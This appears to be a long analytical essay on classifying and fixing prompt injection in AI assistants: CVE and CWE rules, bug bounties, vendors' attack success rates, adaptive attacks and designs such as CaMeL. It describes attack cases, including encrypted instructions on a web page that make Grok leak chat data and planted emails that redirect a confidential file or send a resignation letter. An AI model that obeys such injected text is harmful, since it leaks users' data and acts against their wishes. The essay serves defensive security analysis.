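The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, has had an entry for this since November 2024, based on a submission by Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's directives. The entry places the weakness in "the way these prompts are constructed", which makes it a flaw in the application. It lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term, commenting that the term names an attack and that other weaknesses can also lead to it. The catalogue thus offers a third answer to what injection is, classing it as an attack rather than a weakness or a vulnerability.

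The entry is inconsistent about whether developers can remove the weakness. It says that the model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction, which would mean that no way of constructing the prompt is safe. But it also rates sanitising the input to exclude misleading or dangerous characters as a highly effective mitigation. The first example in the January 2026 version shows when this works. An application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker types a command after one of them. The developer can block the attack by rejecting anything that isn't a CWE number. An email assistant can't use this fix, because an email may contain any text.

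Indirect injection may not belong under CWE-1427. MITRE says a different entry might fit if the main problem is a prompt built from third-party sources that "should not have been trusted". EchoLeak closely matches that description.

CNAs have rarely used the entry. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 CVEs that cite it, the newest from 11 November 2026. This count doesn't measure how common such flaws are, because some, including EchoLeak and GitLab's later leak, have other CWE numbers.

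The records mostly support NVIDIA's view, because they name applications and often point to ordinary code. One concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, a program by a separate developer rather than a DeepSeek model. The record identifies the faulty function and a repaired version, 2.53.0, and lists a second weakness, CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Another record, which GCVE reproduces, concerns a set of tools that Amazon publishes for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs, and customers can upgrade to version 0.8.5. In both cases, "fixed" clearly refers to the application and not to the model.

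MITRE has not settled the matter. In April 2026 it created a category for weaknesses specific to AI, CWE-1446, with a note on gaps in the research. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, it is "still difficult to distinguish" common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. MITRE observes in the note that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, as Thacker would expect. But it also suggests that the distinction between control and data matters less for the catalogue than AI specialists think, because most entries describe insecure behaviour regardless of its cause. By that reasoning, a model's tendency to follow injected instructions could be a weakness in its own right even if every component works as designed.

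In October 2025 the CVE Program's AI Working Group brought the Program's board a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft was meant to clarify when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, and covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models. Board members asked for precise wording to separate vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. The Program does not appear to have published either by December 2026. Its large public forum on AI in July 2026 dealt instead with the growing number of flaws that AI tools find in other software (CVE Program, 2026).

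### Two CNA rules applied to language models

Without a playbook, CNAs have to work from the general rules, two of which are directly relevant to this dispute. The CVE Program has not said how either applies to language models, so the application here is an interpretation of their wording, not official policy.

Rule 4.1.6 covers the bypassing of any "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation technique, so the failure of the classifier in EchoLeak would not normally get a CVE number. A model's training to ignore injected commands is arguably such a technique, since it makes attacks fail more often without ruling them out. If so, an injection that gets past the training is not a vulnerability by itself. The CVE AI Working Group seems to have started from a similar idea. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that injections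 that amount to a bypass of detection should generally get no number, while those that expose personal data or cause another classic security problem can get one.

The rule has two exceptions. The first covers a specific bug in how a technique was implemented. Microsoft's link filter, which missed a valid way of writing a link, would probably qualify. The second covers a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". Some critics insist that training can never protect a model, which strengthens the case under this exception for treating each bypass as a vulnerability. But a defence that stops most attempts is hardly fundamentally ineffective, so the exception probably covers only the weakest measures, such as a single sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in documents.

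The rule covers only the bypass. If private data leaves the system, the leak still has a security impact, and a CNA can assign it a CVE ID.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, CNAs must assign a separate CVE ID to each vulnerable implementation. If there isn't, they must assign a single ID. If they aren't sure, they should assign separate IDs.

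GitLab Duo used Anthropic's Claude in this sense, so what matters is whether a language model can be used securely. For some purposes it clearly can. A model that summarises a public web page as plain text, with no access to private data or tools, has nothing private to leak and no way to send data out. The makers of Duo and Copilot chose riskier uses, so each vulnerable product should get its own number. NVIDIA reaches the same conclusion.

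A narrower question is whether there is a secure way to let a model read strangers' text, handle private data and communicate with the outside world all at once. If the model is the only safeguard, David C's argument implies that there isn't, and the rule would then call for a single CVE number. But Claude and its competitors are separate products, and rule 4.2.13 recommends separate numbers for products that don't share vulnerable code. The likely result would be one CVE for each model, open for as long as anyone used it. The nearest precedent is the single number for the Rapid Reset flaw in HTTP/2, but it identified a particular attack on a protocol, not a general tendency.

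The broader question is closer to the text, where the only test is whether "a secure way" exists. CNAs who are in doubt should also assign each product its own CVE ID. The rule therefore supports the weakness view about models, but a company can't cite the nature of language models as a reason to leave a leak in its own assistant without a CVE ID, because the same rule requires one for the assistant. Rule 4.4.3 similarly recommends that CNAs who can't decide assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

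What counts as a vulnerability can also change. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities because of changes in technology or attitudes, such as those towards plain-text protocols, the CVE Program's example. People once accepted software that sent data unencrypted, but a CNA may now assign it a CVE ID. If assistants that isolate untrusted text become common, the lack of isolation in other assistants could become a vulnerability instead of an accepted weakness, even if their code hasn't changed.

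### What the bug bounties pay for

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show how vendors apply the distinction when money is at stake. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay for some injections, and they decide which ones qualify based mainly on what the injection does.

Google opened a bug bounty programme for AI products in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of qualifying bugs: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The top rewards depend on the harm. According to SecurityWeek, Google offered up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. Neither category covers an injection that only produces a strange answer.

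Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had already made a similar distinction between security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, and "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a product's features. Google says it often shouldn't disable such a feature and should instead add protections against large-scale misuse. The difference from the weakness view is that Google pays for reports of these risks.

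Microsoft typically pays no reward for injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, or for attacks that reveal an assistant's hidden standing instructions. But VulnCheck, a security firm that acts as a CNA, assigned a CVE to a leak of hidden instructions from REMS, a monitoring product made by OpsTree. It is the newest CVE on CIRCL's list. The same behaviour can therefore be a numbered vulnerability in one company's product and ineligible for a reward at another.

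Another exclusion gives Microsoft more discretion. Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports about patterns or categories of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". That is reasonable if a general fix is on the way, since the company learns little from paying for fifty examples of one problem. But Microsoft is always working on defences against prompt injection, so the exclusion could cover almost any new injection report, though the company does review each submission individually. The exclusion also encourages the habit Thacker complains about: treating different bugs as one because they are delivered the same way.

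In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a CVE policy that excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour. Under this policy, the company will generally not reserve CVE numbers for "server-side issues" either, which include many problems in ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems. It covers third-party injections that hijack a victim's agent and cause a harmful action or a leak, even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A researcher can therefore earn a reward for reporting a leak that never receives a public CVE entry.

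To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. This threshold saves OpenAI from reviewing flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. joaxcar's attack on GitLab Duo worked about one time in three, so it would not have qualified. An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If three independent attempts each had a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

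### Reports that stay open

Vendors don't always act on the flaws that researchers report to them. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, mostly agents that write and run code, under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first fifteen. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but had left what Willison calls an alarming number unfixed after the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave them.

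The contrast between the reports supports Thacker's argument. A flaw in Cursor, a code editor, let an attacker leak data through image addresses in diagrams. Another, in GitHub Copilot, let an attacker use injected text to edit a settings file so that the assistant no longer asked before running commands. Both flaws have CVE numbers, and in each case the developer could change a particular piece of code. By contrast, Google's coding agent Jules had unrestricted access to the internet, and Rehberger found that Devin, a similar agent, had no protection against injected commands. Willison thinks that most of the flaws left open were ones that couldn't be fixed without making the tool much less useful. In his judgement, some of the products are "insecure as designed".

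These cases are a problem for anyone who uses the weakness view to excuse inaction. If developers must design around a model's obedience, they have failed to do so when they give an agent both open internet access and access to secrets. Willison wrote in 2022 that some systems perhaps shouldn't exist until someone finds a robust solution, and David C gave much the same advice three years later.

In *Grok chat history leak* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI describes an attack by its researcher Rony Utevsky on Grok, xAI's assistant. The attack begins when a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions. A filter that scans the text finds nothing suspicious, but Grok decrypts the instructions with its own tools, follows them and sends private data to an address that the attacker controls. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026),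 on a site that collects AI failures, lists the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and current chat history among the data. The attack worked in roughly 40 percent of about twenty attempts. Adversa told xAI on 3 June 2026 and followed up in August. It could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, and there was no patch, CVE or advisory. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

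Under the interpretation of rule 4.1.6 above, the encryption is a bypass of an imperfect filter and needs no CVE number. The leak is a separate issue because Grok sent private data to an address supplied by an untrusted page. Thacker would call this an unauthorised web request. xAI could restrict such requests without solving prompt injection, so treating prompt injection as a weakness does not justify leaving the leak unfixed.

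Ars Technica compares vendors' guardrails to putting up a rail beside a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers know how to bank a road and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a language model. Supporters of the weakness view think guardrails are the right thing to build, provided they work. Grok's users had no guardrail against this danger for at least eleven weeks after xAI learned of it.

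### Whether users get a warning

The most serious objection is that people get no warning about problems nobody records. A company deciding whether to let employees use an assistant may search the CVE list, find nothing and conclude that the product has had no problems. That search would be almost meaningless if the vendor rarely assigns CVE numbers to server-side flaws. Research based on the list has the same limitation. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed AI flaws disclosed in the list from 2021 to 2025 to see whether the CVE Program captures them adequately, but no analysis of the list alone can count the leaks that vendors left out. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for bringing new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program, though the company sells security products and would benefit from more attention to the subject.

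Supporters can reply that the general warning is already public. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A CVE number for each model would only repeat that warning. An administrator wouldn't learn from it that Grok opens addresses supplied by a web page or that Duo loads outside images, which are the facts a customer could act on.

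This is a good argument against assigning CVE numbers to models, but it doesn't justify the missing records for applications. NVIDIA and Thacker both want exploitable flaws in applications reported as such, and rule 4.2.14 appears to require it. Records are missing in the Grok case because the vendor published nothing, and in OpenAI's case because of its policy on hosted services. That policy is in some tension with rule 4.2.3, which bans excluding flaws solely by type of technology, although the word "generally" leaves OpenAI room to make exceptions.

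A vendor's refusal to assign a CVE number isn't necessarily final. Under rule 4.2.1.2, if a flaw is public and the responsible CNA declines to assign it a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that authority must have another CNA assign the number. This procedure helps only once the flaw is public, so it doesn't help users while a report remains confidential or when a researcher takes the reward and never publishes.

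Vendors can also warn users in their documentation, and the CVE rules give them a reason to. A CNA should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, but under rule 4.1.3.4 it may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented. A vendor therefore has a stronger case for calling its assistant's reading of strangers' mail an accepted weakness if it has told customers plainly that the assistant reads such mail, what private data the assistant can reach at the same time, and where it can send that data.

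## The view that a fix is a lower attack success rate

The companies that train language models concentrate on how often a stranger's instructions will work, which a customer can't learn just from knowing that an assistant reads strangers' mail. They compare prompt injection to fraud and phishing, which banks and email providers fight every day without expecting to eliminate. On this view, no single patch fixes the problem. A vendor makes progress by lowering its attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test) and by responding to new attacks more quickly.

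OpenAI took this position in December 2025, when it updated Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The company wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult, and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It wants users eventually to trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who understands security, though such a colleague can still fall for a good enough scam.

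A month earlier, Anthropic had said much the same about its own browser agent, a Chrome extension for its model Claude. It wrote that no browser agent is immune, and that even a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". Anthropic published its rates, but OpenAI's post gives none from before or after the Atlas update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". She wrote that OpenAI's statement raised doubts about whether agents can ever work safely across the open web.

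### How developers harden a model

One method is to train the model to prioritize instructions by their source. The developer ranks its own rules first, then those of the company that built the product, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, should have no authority of its own. The developer trains the model on conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one, and rewards it for following the higher one. The model learns the ranking as a habit, and no separate mechanism enforces it, so an attacker can look for wording that makes the model misjudge where some text came from, or that presents the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task.

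Adversarial training adds examples of successful attacks to a model's training. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude when it recognises them and refuses to comply. OpenAI trained another language model to find new attacks. This attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise its draft, and repeats the cycle several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the attacker more likely to reuse approaches that succeeded. Outsiders have a harder job because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

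In one attack OpenAI demonstrated, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker receives no data, so closing a channel for data leaks would not stop the attack. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on newly discovered attacks and delivered it to all Atlas users. It calls this cycle of finding attacks and training against them a rapid response loop, and says it can also add techniques it sees real attackers using.

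Classifiers scan incoming text for likely injections. Microsoft's XPIA classifier did this in EchoLeak but missed the attack. Anthropic's figures from November 2025 allow a comparison between the effect of classifiers and that of the model. An attack program that combined known techniques had 100 attempts at each browser environment in a test set. Without any safeguards, 13.8 percent of its attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0 percent against the newer Opus 4.5. The safeguards from the extension's first release lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6 percent. Improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4 percent, and lowered the rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9 percent. Better filtering therefore reduced the success rate more than the newer model did.

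Developers also monitor what the agent tries to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting called auto mode that scans incoming text and uses a second classifier to block tool calls it flags as dangerous. An attack has to get past both. The second classifier classifies each call separately and can be wrong, unlike a design in which ordinary code forbids the action outright.

OpenAI also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where it doesn't need an account, read its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow tasks. Keeping the agent logged out puts private data out of its reach, which helps even when the hardening fails.

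### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent and k is 100, this is about 63 percent. Reducing p tenfold, to 0.1 percent, still leaves a chance of about 9.5 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. At that rate, the formula gives a 79 percent chance of a breach after eight attempts and almost 100 percent after forty. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

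The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of this kind had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three.

Whether this is good news depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose ten companies use an assistant. Nine have set it up so that attacks never succeed, and at the tenth each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who picks a company at random and makes 100 attempts there has about a 10 percent chance of getting in, far below the 63 percent that the formula gives. An attacker who knows which company is vulnerable will almost certainly get in with the same number of attempts.

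An attacker who studies each failure and changes the wording is also more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a calculation based on the first-attempt rate will underestimate the risk. Copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent that summarises it. However, each failed attempt gives a defender who is monitoring for attacks a chance to notice the attacker.

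### Results for the models of 2026

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. The September 2026 card for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 covers five tests of injection. Anthropic released that model's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Most of the tests involve Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Its automated attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The bracketed figures in the table are results with Anthropic's own injection safeguards switched on. These safeguards are classifiers it calls probes and, in the browser test, the check on tool calls.

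| Test of Fable 5.1 | Scenarios | Attempts at each | How far the attacker adapted | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | Up to 15 | Not at all; people wrote the attacks against other models | 0.1% at one attempt; 1.0% chance of a success within 15 | Not applicable |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 40 | 200 | Trained on the same scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 9.26% (2.05%) | 31 (18) |
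| Coding, stronger Shade | 40 | 200 | Trained for longer on the same scenarios, with more varied attacks | 56.87% (12.80%) | 38 (36) |
| Computer use, Shade | 14 | 200 | Optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% (0.07%) | 2 (2) |
| Browser use | 110 | 10 | Not at all; testers developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (0%) | 10 (0) |

The benchmark is the closest of these to an independent public test. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked well across different models. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a 9.2 percent chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Most of the others fell between 24 and 53 percent.

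Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not attacked. People tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking, which makes that model do worse, so leaving those models out makes the comparison fairer. But it means that Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 1.0 percent measures its resistance to attacks made for other models.

In the coding results, the same safeguard can look effective or nearly useless depending on the measure. Against the stronger Shade, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87 to 12.80 percent, but they reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success only from 38 to 36. The probes would seriously hinder an attacker who can send one email and must then wait, but would make little difference to one who can make 200 attempts.

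These rates also describe a whole product, whose parts can interfere with one another. Anthropic added a separate classifier to prevent misuse. When it flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to inject in these tests. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result is encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so they may have contained the milder attacks.

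A newer model isn't always more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.28 percent of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.64 percent against Fable 5.1. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Against the stronger Shade, Sonnet 5's rate was 19.47 percent when it reasoned at length before acting and 40.30 percent when it didn't. Gray Swan had earlier mislabelled some runs of this kind, and Anthropic had to correct figures from previous system cards.

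OpenAI got its numbers using GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. Direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against its sister model Terra, and 2.94 percent against another sister model, Luna. Only the indirect rate is relevant to leaks like EchoLeak, and for Sol it is about 75 times the direct rate.

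These figures don't measure how much the industry has improved since 2025, because the tests differed. Anthropic's browser test of November 2025 gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each environment, while the test of September 2026 used ready-made attacks and allowed ten. The drop from 8.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.64 percent for Fable 5.1 therefore combines the effects of a better model and an easier test. Comparisons within a single test are safer. In the 2026 browser test, attacks succeeded in 6.04 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1's immediate predecessor, so the newer version had improved.

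### When the attacker adapts

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. Researchers commonly test defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they don't adjust to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of twelve published defences. Some were defences against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

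Their attacks follow the same simple loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Either programs or people can run this loop, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition the researchers organised.

Two of the defences show how much the loop can raise attack success rates. One marks text by its source with special delimiters and tells the model which parts to attend to. The other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. An adaptive search raised the success rate above 95 percent for both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks against the first and 178 against the second.

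The paper refutes the near-zero rates, but it doesn't directly test OpenAI's claim that hardening makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers traditionally do, and test whether a defence can be broken rather than how much effort that takes. They also tested each defence alone, whereas commercial products combine several. Still, for defences that rely on careful prompt wording, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. That suggests such defences add little to the effort an attack takes.

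Anthropic's September tests showed a similar pattern in a commercial model. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93 percent. The scenarios were the same, and the main change was that Gray Swan had trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 had looked more resistant than Fable 5.1 in the earlier test but looked much less resistant in the later one, so a buyer who relied on the earlier figures would have chosen the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

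Anthropic regards Shade, the new attacker, as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade practises on the same scenarios it is tested on and real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent. This argument is reasonable for a company's internal tools but weaker for products that anyone can buy. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, fill an account with invented mail and rehearse there before writing to the victim.

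Some defences did hold up under adaptive attack. In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, although Anthropic doesn't report a result for its stronger version there. The browser test had no successes in 1,100 attempts once auto mode was on, but this is weaker evidence because the attacks were ready-made. OpenAI's caution about the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is relevant here too, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

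### Whether a rate can serve as a security boundary

Critics object that even a low success rate isn't a security boundary, because an attacker can try again. In August 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved since then, but the stronger Shade still broke into all forty coding scenarios with Opus 5, even with the probes on.

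Developers can reply that most security is a matter of probability. A thief with a stolen bank card has one chance in 10,000 of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one guess, and three chances in 10,000 if the bank blocks the card after three guesses. People still rely on PINs, just as they rely on spam filters and fraud detection that miss some cases every day.

The comparison with a PIN fails because the success rate of attacks on a language model depends on the attacker's skill. The odds of guessing a random PIN can be calculated from the number of digits, whoever is guessing. A model's attack success rate can only be measured against the attackers who have tried so far, and a better attacker can raise it from 3 percent to 91 percent without the vendor changing anything. A bank also limits the number of guesses, while anyone can keep emailing an assistant's user.

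Fraud is a closer match, since fraudsters adapt too. Banks can tolerate some fraud because they can limit the size of payments, reverse many fraudulent ones, refund customers and measure their losses. A shopping agent could work under similar conditions. Stolen mail is different because no one can make the attacker forget it, and the victim may never learn of the theft. The developers' reply is therefore much stronger for a shopping agent than for one that reads a company's mail.

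OpenAI's comparison with scams also leaves out that the potential victims are alike. A fraudulent email that deceives one employee may not deceive the next, but colleagues who use the same assistant rely on the same model. This also helps the defender, because OpenAI could give all Atlas users the hardened model at once, whereas training a workforce to recognise phishing takes a long time and never reaches everyone.

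The value of a lower rate also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Suppose an attacker sends one injection to 1,000 users and each copy works independently with a probability of 1 percent. The attacker can expect about ten victims and is almost certain to get at least one. If hardening reduces the rate to 0.1 percent, the expected number of victims falls to one, which greatly benefits the users as a group. But the chance of at least one success is still about 63 percent. If all 1,000 users work for the same company and any one of their mailboxes would give the attacker what they want, the company has gained much less than the tenfold reduction suggests.

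Some products, though, have almost no protection available except a low attack success rate. The recruiter's screening model and Thacker's AI security analyst are clear examples. The resignation letter is a borderline case because a confirmation step could stop it, but only if the user read the message before approving it. In such products, lowering the rate from 8 percent to 1 percent does reduce harm, and people who dismiss rates altogether can suggest little besides not building the product.

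On this view, it is fairly clear what "improved" means but not what "fixed" means. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a rate at which it would call injection fixed, and both write as if no such rate exists. A vendor can truthfully say that a particular injection no longer works, or that a given attacker's success rate has fallen by half on a given set of scenarios. Either claim applies only to the model the vendor tested, so someone has to test again once the vendor replaces that model or a classifier starts sending requests to an older one.

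## The view that only a change of design fixes the class

Some security researchers want a fix that would still hold if the vendor replaced the model or attackers improved. They assume the model will eventually obey an injected instruction, and ask what that instruction could then accomplish. On this view, fixing prompt injection as a class requires an architectural fix, meaning a design in which code outside the model prevents the harm even if the model does everything the attacker asks.

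Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they recommend building agents that do less.

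### Rules that remove one ingredient

The simplest designs leave out one of the conditions for a leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even behind a filter said to catch 95 percent of attacks.

His advice is for users as well as developers. Many assistants accept tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside services, so a user can assemble the trifecta from tools that are safe on their own. Vendors can block the routes by which data could leave their own products, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined. A single tool can also supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read issues posted by strangers, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that leaked that private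 code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

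Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer can stop the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment with no real data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing something. The rule therefore covers OpenAI's example of the unwanted resignation letter, in which no data reached the attacker. But the rule still lets an agent without private data read strangers' text and act on it, so an injection could make that agent post spam.

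Both rules are too coarse for an email assistant, which has to read strangers' mail, know the user's affairs and send replies. If the user wants all three, the rules offer little protection besides having a person approve the assistant's actions. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts each piece of data instead of the whole assistant.

### CaMeL and one email attack

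CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a planning model can use tools but sees only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which an ordinary software interpreter then runs.

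The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the design, describes a policy as a Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the draft budget. This is Willison's example with a confidential file in place of a meeting reminder. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, fetches the budget, and sends it to that address. But the latest email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

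The interpreter fetches the attacker's email and labels it untrusted. The quarantined model reads the email and obeys it, returning the attacker's address. The answer passes the interpreter's check because it has the form of an email address. The injection has now succeeded against the model. An assistant with two models but no labels would send the attacker the budget. CaMeL's designers found this flaw in the dual LLM pattern.

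In CaMeL, the address inherits the email's untrusted label. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter either refuses to take the last step or asks the user, and the leak happens only if the user approves it.

A cruder attack, such as an email telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, would fail sooner. The quarantined model might comply, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program contains no such step. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimate how often these limits alone would stop an attack. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in the banking part of the AgentDojo tests, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Only the other 47 tested the labels and policies.

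Some requests undo this protection. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests with the policies switched off, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, with a branch for each tool. Two attacks succeeded this way.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees, under certain assumptions, that text the assistant reads cannot add a step to the program and that no tool call runs unless it satisfies that tool's policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind designs of this kind. The user, the planning model and the tools must be trustworthy, and the data labels and policies must be correct. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, or a tool's description contains an injection, the planning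 model will read it and the guarantee no longer applies.

The interpreter also has to track every flow of data, and Garby and colleagues found two side channels that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't track. One arises because the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. A later step can disclose that fact without breaking any policy.

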